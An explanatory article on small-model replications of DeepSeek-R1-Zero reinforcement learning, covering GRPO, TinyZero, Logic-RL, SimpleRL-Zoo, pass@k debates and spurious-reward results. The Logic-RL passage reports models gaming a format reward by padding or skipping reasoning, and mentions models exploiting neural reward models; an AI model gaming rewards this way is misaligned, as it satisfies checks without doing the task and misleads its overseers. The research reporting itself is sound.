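# Small-scale replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and their dependence on the base model

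## What is R1-Zero-style training, and did it work on small models?

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A base model can continue an essay or a half-finished proof, but it has not yet been tuned to follow instructions. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples, and then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its own output. R1-Zero-style training, or zero RL, skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

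R1-Zero-style training is named after DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length.

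DeepSeek published its models' weights but not the training code or data, as *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes, so anyone who wanted to test the method on smaller models had to rebuild it. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Within weeks, small teams were trying the method on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are evidence about the training method, not about what AI can do now.

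### How the training works

At each training step, DeepSeek drew 32 questions with known answers, and the current model wrote 16 responses, called rollouts, to each. A program then graded all 512 rollouts. For math problems, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. A rollout received a further reward for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags before the answer. The prompt asked for this format but gave no advice on how to reason.

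Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek chose not to grade reasoning tasks with a second neural network because, in large runs, it had seen models learn to score well with such a network without getting better at the tasks.

The rewards then have to become changes in the model. DeepSeek's algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same question. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

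advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of a question's eight rollouts are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct rollouts more probable and those in the wrong rollouts less probable. All the tokens in a rollout share its advantage, so training also reinforces muddled reasoning when the rollout ends in a correct answer.

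A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others are correct, about +2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight and about +0.38 if seven are correct. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds some of the time, which is one reason to doubt that it would work on small models.

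GRPO also limits how far a single batch of rollouts can move the model, by a rule called clipping. Let the ratio be a token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the rollout. For each token, training tries to increase

the smaller of: ratio × advantage, and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice for ε is 0.2. Suppose a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.10. Training gains by raising that probability as far as 0.12, and beyond that point the formula offers no further gain, so the push stops. For a token in a wrong rollout the downward push stops at 0.08. Taking the smaller of the two quantities leaves room for repairs: if the probability of the token in the correct rollout has slipped to 0.07, training can still pull it back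 up. (DeepSeek writes the ratio for a whole response, while Xie and colleagues write it token by token, as here.)

Clipping has no effect on the first update after a batch of rollouts, because the ratio is then exactly 1. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, divided them into 16 portions and made one update on each, so by the second update the model had changed and the ratio could differ from 1. DeepSeek warns that a low ε discards the learning signal for many tokens and that a high ε can make training unstable. For DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, it set ε to 10, which is far looser than 0.2. The full GRPO objective also includes a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

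### TinyZero: an arithmetic game

On 24 January 2025, within days of DeepSeek's release, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published *TinyZero*, a small reproduction built around the number game Countdown. The player must combine a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 4, 7 and 25 and a target of 53, a player might first try 25 × 4 − 7 = 93, which is too high, then 4 + 7 + 25 = 36, which is too low, and then 25 + 7 × 4 = 53. A program can check any expression immediately, and a player who tests several combinations does better than one who stops at the first.

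Pan and colleagues reported that a base model with 3 billion parameters learned to search for solutions and verify them, and that anyone could repeat the run for less than $30. Their code needed one GPU for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and two for the 3-billion-parameter model.

They announced the results in a thread on X, along with several quick comparisons. In the first, they trained base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. The smallest guessed an answer and stopped. The models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned to search, check and revise, and scored much higher. In the instructions for the code, the team wrote of the 0.5-billion model that "we know it fails to learn reasoning". GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the sampled rollouts, so if a model almost never tries a second combination, there is little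 searching to reinforce. This could explain the smallest model's failure, but the team did not test it.

They also started one run from an instruct model, a version already tuned to follow instructions. It learned faster than the base model and wrote more orderly text, but ended at about the same score. This supports DeepSeek's decision to skip fine-tuning, at least for a task as narrow as Countdown.

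The choice of algorithm seemed to matter little. The team tried GRPO, the older PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains an extra network to estimate how well a response is going, and PRIME, which adds estimated rewards for intermediate steps. Long reasoning appeared with all three. The team had not tuned the settings and declined to rank the methods.

When trained on multiplication, the model learned to split a product into easier parts, such as 37 × 24 into 37 × 20 plus 37 × 4, instead of searching. So in these runs, reinforcement learning taught the model whatever procedure earned rewards on the task, rather than switching on one general reasoning skill.

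These results come from a thread and a code release with public training logs, and the team said a paper would follow. The team claimed validity only for Countdown, not for reasoning in general. Every model in the size comparison was a Qwen2.5 model, and a Llama model of similar size later did much worse at Countdown.

### Logic-RL: knights and knaves

In February 2025, Xie and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research Asia and the investment firm Ubiquant, published a fuller account of a small replication, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these logic puzzles, each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight,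 Oliver would be a knave. Both halves of his "if and only if" would then be false, which would make his whole statement true, but a knave cannot make a true statement. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

Such puzzles suit training experiments because a program can generate as many as the researchers want, each with exactly one solution, and can make them harder by adding people. Adding people also lowers the chance that a random guess is correct, from 1 in 8 with three people to 1 in 128 with seven.

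The reward was the sum of a format score and an answer score. The format score was +1 if the response followed the required layout and −1 otherwise. The answer score was +2 if the model identified everyone correctly, −1.5 if it made any mistake, and −2 if the answer was missing or unreadable.

Xie and colleagues had to revise the layout rule several times because the model kept satisfying it without reasoning as intended. Some responses skipped the thinking section, put the reasoning inside the answer tags, or went back to thinking after the answer. Others guessed repeatedly, or filled the thinking section with a copy of the question or the words "thinking process here". A reward computed by a program is harder to exploit than one computed by a neural network, but the early versions of this program still had loopholes. The researchers responded by requiring each tag to appear once and in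 the right order, with real reasoning in between and an answer that the program could extract. They also put the opening tag of the thinking section at the end of the prompt, which made the layout much easier for a base model to follow.

The main run used fewer than 5,000 puzzles, with three to seven people each, and lasted 3,600 steps. The share of puzzles solved changed as follows:

| People in the puzzle | Before training | After training |
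|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.89 |

DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, averaged 0.81 on the same puzzles. The eight-person row is the most informative because the training set contained no puzzles that large, so a model could not have solved them by recalling memorized solutions.

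Xie and colleagues also tested directly for memorization. They took training puzzles the model had solved, changed one person's statement or reordered the statements, and counted how often the model then failed. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new puzzles with little or no increase in these failures, whereas fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers raised accuracy only slightly and made the failures increase rapidly.

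The algorithm was a modified form of REINFORCE++, a method related to GRPO. In a side-by-side test, PPO reached the best accuracy but trained much more slowly, and GRPO came last on nearly every measure. The choice of algorithm seemed to matter less in TinyZero, though models in both projects learned with every method tried.

### Longer responses and the "aha moment"

The average response in Logic-RL grew almost linearly from about 500 tokens to about 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps. DeepSeek had reported similar growth in R1-Zero, a model about a hundred times larger. DeepSeek had also described an "aha moment", when an intermediate version of R1-Zero interrupted its algebra to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Xie and colleagues found no equivalent in Logic-RL. Their model was already doing some checking and exploring of alternatives by step 10, and words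 such as "verify" and "check" became gradually more frequent over the first 1,800 steps.

DeepSeek's own counts are less dramatic than the anecdote. As a group, the reflective words its researchers tracked rose gradually to five to seven times their initial frequency. Only particular words changed abruptly. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to that change.

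Longer responses also don't prove that reasoning is improving. Xie and colleagues compared two runs that used the same algorithm and base model but differed in their settings and in the difficulty of their data. In one run, accuracy rose while responses became slightly shorter, and in the other, responses kept getting longer but accuracy did not improve. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot show what causes length to grow, but it does show that length and accuracy don't always rise together.

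### From puzzles to mathematics

*Logic-RL* reports that training on puzzles alone improved the model at competition mathematics, by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on problems from the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) of 2022 and 2023. The absolute gains are more modest: in Xie and colleagues' charts, the model starts by solving 4 AIME problems and 29 AMC problems, and the relative gains imply about 9 and 40 after 1,500 steps. Four years of AIME contain 120 problems (two 15-problem exams a year), so the model improved from roughly 3% to 7.5%. Its AIME scores at checkpoints during training ranged from 3 to 10 problems, which suggests that a difference of five could be partly chance. The AMC gain of 11 problems is stronger evidence that training on puzzles helped with mathematics.

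The main run was not strictly zero RL, because it began from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model already tuned to follow instructions. The researchers chose it because instruct models scored slightly higher. They also tried the plain base model, and its accuracy and reward curves were almost identical, though its responses lengthened somewhat faster. They gave up on a third candidate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because it kept writing Python code instead of following the required format. *SynLogic* (2025) later trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a wider range of logic tasks. Responses again became longer and reflection appeared, so the pattern does not depend on instruction tuning.

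Training on mathematics itself gave more mixed results, including for DeepSeek. Early in the project, its researchers tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As the responses grew longer, they became repetitive and were no more likely to be correct. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and in *DeepSeek-R1* it advises others to use large models when they test reinforcement learning from scratch.

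There is good evidence that R1-Zero-style training works at 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B for over 10,000 steps and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, did better from the same base model in a tenth of the steps, using plain PPO and simple rule-based rewards, and they released their code and data. However, DeepSeek reached 72.6% with less compute by fine-tuning the same model on responses from DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning, so imitating a larger model was the better choice for someone who only wants a capable small one.

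DeepSeek's own appendix also contains an exception to its advice about size. The company applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model with extra training in mathematics. It chose this model because Alibaba released it in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, the first public reasoning model, so its training text could not have included such models' output. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek had earlier failed with a different 7-billion-parameter model. Its training methods may have improved in the meantime, but the two models had also learned from different text before reinforcement learning began. The SimpleRL-Zoo team later tested how much the starting model matters by running one recipe on ten models.

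## How much did the result depend on the base model?

Most early replications started from Qwen2.5 models, so they could not show whether zero RL works on base models in general. Two months after DeepSeek's report, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) tested one recipe on ten base models: Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small-24B.

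### One recipe, ten models

Every run used GRPO with eight rollouts per question. The training problems, about 8,000 per run, came from two public datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5). The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for format. Batch size, clipping range and most other settings were the same throughout. But the comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the weaker models got easier problems and a plainer prompt, and the two largest had a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model.

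The table gives scores in percent, before and after training, for six of the ten models. The last column shows the average score on six mathematics tests, including GSM8K and MATH-500, a held-out set of 500 MATH problems.

| Base model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 10.6 → 22.0 |
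| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 40.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 37.2 → 59.5 |

The "before" scores use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, while the "after" scores use random sampling. For a fairer comparison, Zeng and colleagues also tested the models on AIME 2024 with 32 sampled answers per problem both before and after training. Mistral-Small-24B rose from 0.5% to 13.1% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 8.6% to 24.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.2%.

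All ten models improved on average, but large differences between them remained. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher before training than Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or DeepSeek-Math-7B did afterwards. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had failed at Countdown in TinyZero, improved from 12.1% to 20.9%, almost matching a trained Llama model with 16 times as many parameters.

Some of the gain probably came from the models learning to answer properly. Mistral-Small-24B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 31.7% to 78.8% after training on only eight thousand mathematics problems, which cannot have taught it the law or history that MMLU also covers. Base models often ignore instructions or fail to stop writing, and once training corrects this, their scores better reflect what they already knew.

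### Was the extra length reasoning?

Responses became longer in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 training iterations. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this limit kept its responses from growing, and that the MATH problems were too easy for it to need longer answers.

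To check whether the added text was useful, the researchers tracked the truncation rate, the share of responses cut off at the length limit. It stayed below 5% for most models while their finished responses grew steadily. Mistral-7B had a high truncation rate, and its responses contained incoherent text in a mixture of languages, although a plot of their average length would have suggested healthy growth.

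The researchers also used GPT-4o to label four behaviours in the models' answers to olympiad problems: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working through cases. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, checking and working through cases became three to four times as common. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed, because they already showed these behaviours before reinforcement learning. This makes Qwen2.5 models, which most early replications used, poorly suited to studying how reflection emerges.

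Counting words such as "wait" and "recheck", as DeepSeek and the Logic-RL team did, can miss changes in how a model reasons. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, these words stayed rare throughout training, while the reasoning behaviors that GPT-4o labeled in its outputs became clearly more frequent. The model often recalculated a result without using any of these words.

### What makes a run fail

Three of Zeng and colleagues' side experiments help to explain why some base models failed in other hands.

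One experiment compared the usual reward with a stricter one that gave −1 to any response without its final answer in a box. Under that rule, a correct answer without a box scores lower than a wrong answer inside one, so training can make sound reasoning less probable. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the rule from the start but still did worse late in training. However, Logic-RL used a format reward successfully, and *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter model, needed a rule that the response end immediately after the closing answer tag. With a looser rule, its responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat.

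Problem difficulty mattered just as much. Mistral-7B did worse the harder its training problems were, and on MATH levels 3 to 5 its training collapsed. GRPO provides no learning signal on a question when all the rollouts are wrong. As a rough illustration, a model with a 4.2% chance of solving each problem (Mistral-7B's MATH-500 score) gets at least one correct answer in eight attempts about 29% of the time. With a 21.2% chance (its GSM8K score), that rises to 85%. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, gained least from the easiest problems, presumably because it already solved most of them.

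Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning also worsened the final result. Zeng and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the base model at the start of reinforcement learning but lower at the end, and checking and backtracking never became as common. Fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset had a similar effect. The best average score after reinforcement learning was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 48.2% after 10 steps, 44.6% after 20, and 34.0% after 4,000. A model that has learned to imitate short, direct solutions produces fewer rollouts that explore or check, so reinforcement learning has fewer examples of those behaviors to reinforce.

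### A length bias in GRPO

Response length can also grow because of a flaw in the algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that the original GRPO formula adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a response and then divides by the number of tokens. Take a question that two of eight rollouts answer correctly, so that each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. Suppose one wrong answer is 100 tokens long and another is 1,000:

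- In the short answer, each token receives −0.58 ÷ 100 = −0.0058.
- In the long answer, each token receives −0.58 ÷ 1,000 = −0.00058.

Training therefore penalises each token of the long answer only a tenth as much. Over many updates, wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, training favours shorter ones because it rewards each of their tokens more.

Liu and colleagues also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops that division, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. It also divides the total by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of the response's own length. In the example, every token of both wrong answers then gets −0.25 divided by that constant.

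"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with each. Response length and reward at first rose together under both methods. After the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with about the same accuracy. The paper found that several popular implementations of PPO, including the one in Open-Reasoner-Zero, also contain the division by response length that Dr. GRPO removes, so this bias may have inflated response lengths in projects that never used GRPO.

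Division by length cannot explain why answers grew longer in SimpleRL-Zoo, because Zeng and colleagues had already dropped it. The labelled changes in behaviour are a better explanation there. However, *Ring-Zero* reports that answers kept growing even on simple questions that the model already got right at the first attempt.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models reflect on their own work before any reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH questions to several base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Nearly all of them sometimes did, and DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. The "aha moment" that DeepSeek described was therefore an increase in something the base model could already do. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026)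 reviews later work and lists several studies that reached the same conclusion. It also cites a report that self-verification emerged during zero RL at the trillion-parameter scale, but notes that the report does not include a measurement of how often the base model reflected.

### Do the starting behaviours cause the improvement?

Qwen models check their work and respond well to training, but this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. They might, for instance, respond well because they know more mathematics. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested the link by changing a model's behaviour before training it.

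"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B by training both on Countdown for 250 steps, using TinyZero's code and PPO. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check results, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. Llama showed little of this behavior at any stage.

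The researchers then "primed" Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had asked to display particular behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama primed with checking and backtracking matched or exceeded Qwen's 60%. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer, provided the examples still showed the behaviours. Llama ended at only about 30–35% when the reasoning in the examples was empty or was replaced with filler of the same length, which helps to rule out fine-tuning itself and the room to write more as explanations.

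In a further experiment, the team took the pretraining data from mathematical web pages rather than Countdown. They selected one set of pages that contained the behaviours and another that lacked them, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the version trained on the first set performed about as well as Qwen, while the version trained on the second improved little. Exposure to Qwen's style cannot explain the difference, because Qwen rewrote both sets.

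This is good evidence of cause and effect, but only for one small Llama model on a game that depends on search. A model also seems to need little of the behaviour to begin with, since Llama-3.1-8B increased its checking without any priming in Zeng and colleagues' runs. The important factor may be how often the behaviour leads to a reward. In an artificial setting, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learned a new action once that action had succeeded in enough groups of attempts. The number of groups needed could be calculated before training, and it held across several learning rates, versions of GRPO and model sizes.

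Fine-tuning helped Llama but hurt Mistral-Small-24B, perhaps because the training examples differed. Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama examples of a solver trying, failing and trying again, while the examples given to Mistral went straight to the answer.

### Giving Llama more mathematics first

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the base model on a much larger scale. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 8,000 MATH problems. Qwen improved steadily, but Llama began giving a boxed answer immediately and then repeating itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, and its scores barely changed. The problems came from MATH levels 3 to 5, the range on which Mistral-7B had failed, so their difficulty may have contributed to Llama's collapse.

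Wang and colleagues then put Llama through mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. They trained it on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion more from one of three data mixtures. Before any reinforcement learning, its MATH-500 score rose from 7.4% to between 25.8% and 31.4%, depending on the mixture. After reinforcement learning, the best version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

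That version's final mixture included 30% long reasoning examples, many of them generated by DeepSeek models, so it had partly imitated models that already reasoned at length. But the version trained on short solutions was only slightly behind, which suggests that ordinary mathematical text and worked problems produced most of the improvement. The quality of the text mattered too. In smaller trials, one collection of mathematical web pages gave large gains, while another, FineMath-4plus, gave little and left Llama prone to the same repetition. Liu and colleagues got better results from a Llama model further pretrained on FineMath data. They agree with Wang and colleagues that extra mathematical training before reinforcement learning raises the level Llama can reach with it.

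A base model's ordinary test score does not fully predict how well it will perform after reinforcement learning. Llama checkpoints after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after reinforcement learning. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, may be a better predictor. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and found that those with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

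### New abilities, or better odds?

Pass@k is also central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model with a 5% chance on each of two problems therefore has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@128 of 99.9%. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@128 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

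Zeng and colleagues found no such loss in Mistral-Small-24B. The trained model's average pass@k across AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 was 13 to 30 percentage points higher than the base model's at every k up to 128. They concluded that training had improved the model's reasoning rather than merely reordering answers it could already give.

A month later, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, partly using models that Zeng and colleagues had released. They tested the trained Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

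A base model that gets hundreds of attempts could score higher through lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k they tested. They argue that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it can already produce, and that distillation can teach it new ones.

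The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Yue and colleagues did not test Mistral-Small-24B. Before training, that model's answers almost never included self-checking, while those of the larger Qwen models already did, so it had more room to improve. Yue and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes answers less varied than the 1.0 that was standard in SimpleRL-Zoo. Zeng and colleagues' result is based on two small contests.

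Later experiments support much of Yue and colleagues' account, but not the claim that training adds nothing new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each within 64 attempts. But GSM8K is easy, and the paper also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

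Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the decline at large k. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. If even one of eight rollouts on a problem is correct, the model's success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can do little to raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on a few solutions.

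Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. GRPO would get no training signal from such problems, but here wrong answers carried a reward of −1, so training could make them less probable and other answers more probable. The experiment is strong evidence that the base model's pass@k is not a fixed ceiling.

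The result seems to depend on both the starting point and the length of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas applying it after fine-tuning only improved the odds on problems the model could already solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that hard problems do most to extend what a model can solve, but that long training on them makes it forget easier ones. The forgetting can outweigh the gains in a subject the model already knows well, so that pass@k falls, while pass@k can rise in an unfamiliar subject because there is less to forget. This would fit both the decline in the Qwen models and the growth in Mistral-Small-24B, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test the Mistral model.

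## What happened when Qwen models were rewarded at random?

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a base model can already do, a capable base model might improve even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen2.5 model with extra training in mathematics. The same GRPO training raised the model's score with each of five different rewards, including one assigned at random, as if by a coin toss.

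### The five rewards

The team trained the model for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a public collection of math problems, with 16 rollouts per question. Every reward was either 0 or 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | MATH-500 after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The final answer matches the known one | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the untrained model's most common one | 76.5% | 27.1 |
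| Incorrect label | The answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | Chance, with a probability of 50% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format | The response contains something in an answer box | 63.2% | 13.8 |

For the majority vote, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each training question from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct. For the incorrect labels, they kept only the questions on which the most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. They suggest two reasons why this could still help. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reasoning that leads to them may be largely sound, and a response can match a label only if it states a readable final answer. Neither reason applies to the coin toss, because its result doesn't depend on the response.

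The researchers call a reward spurious if it is barely related, unrelated or negatively related to whether the answer is correct. The ranking of the spurious rewards depends partly on when training stops. At step 150, the model scored 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with the coin toss, but by step 300 the coin toss led.

The model also improved with reward probabilities other than 0.5. At 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, it eventually gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, the chance that any of a question's 16 rollouts earns a reward is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, so on average only about one of the 64 questions in each step produced nonzero advantages for GRPO to learn from. With a probability of zero, every advantage was zero, so the score did not change. However, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised the same model's performance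 with one random seed and lowered it with another.

Results were more mixed on harder tests. On AIME 2024, rewarding correct answers added 15.3 points, rewarding format added 10.3, and incorrect labels and random rewards added 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewarding correct answers was clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about 2 points may mean nothing on tests this small. They suspect the 2025 questions were less similar to what the model had seen in pretraining, which left less for a spurious reward to bring out.

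The results also varied by model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% and improved clearly with every reward that depended on the content of the response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained about 7 points when rewarded for either correct answers or majority-vote answers, but nothing from the spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B, a model with open training data, started at 9.0% and gained about 16 points when rewarded for correct answers, but little or nothing from the other rewards.

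Shao and colleagues then tried two training methods that other researchers had recently proposed. One uses a single training example, and the other rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority answer on the test questions. Both worked consistently on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. When a method raises a Qwen model's score, the improvement may therefore depend on using Qwen.

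### Code reasoning

To explain the difference between models, the researchers read the models' answers and noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python. One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short program, followed it with the output 10.816653826391969, and then gave the exact answer, 3√13. It had no way to run the program, so it had predicted the output as text, accurate to 14 decimal places.

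Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. It can produce errors that running the code would not. When asked to write 999 in base six, the model wrote a suitable program but predicted the output 4323 instead of 4343. When the researchers reworded the question as a story about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model used no code and got the right answer. They infer that the model's pretraining text contained many code-assisted solutions to questions worded like those in MATH.

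Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, and those answers were right far more often than answers without code. The next table compares the model with others, and the last column shows the effect of forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of forcing Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
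| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% → 60.4% |
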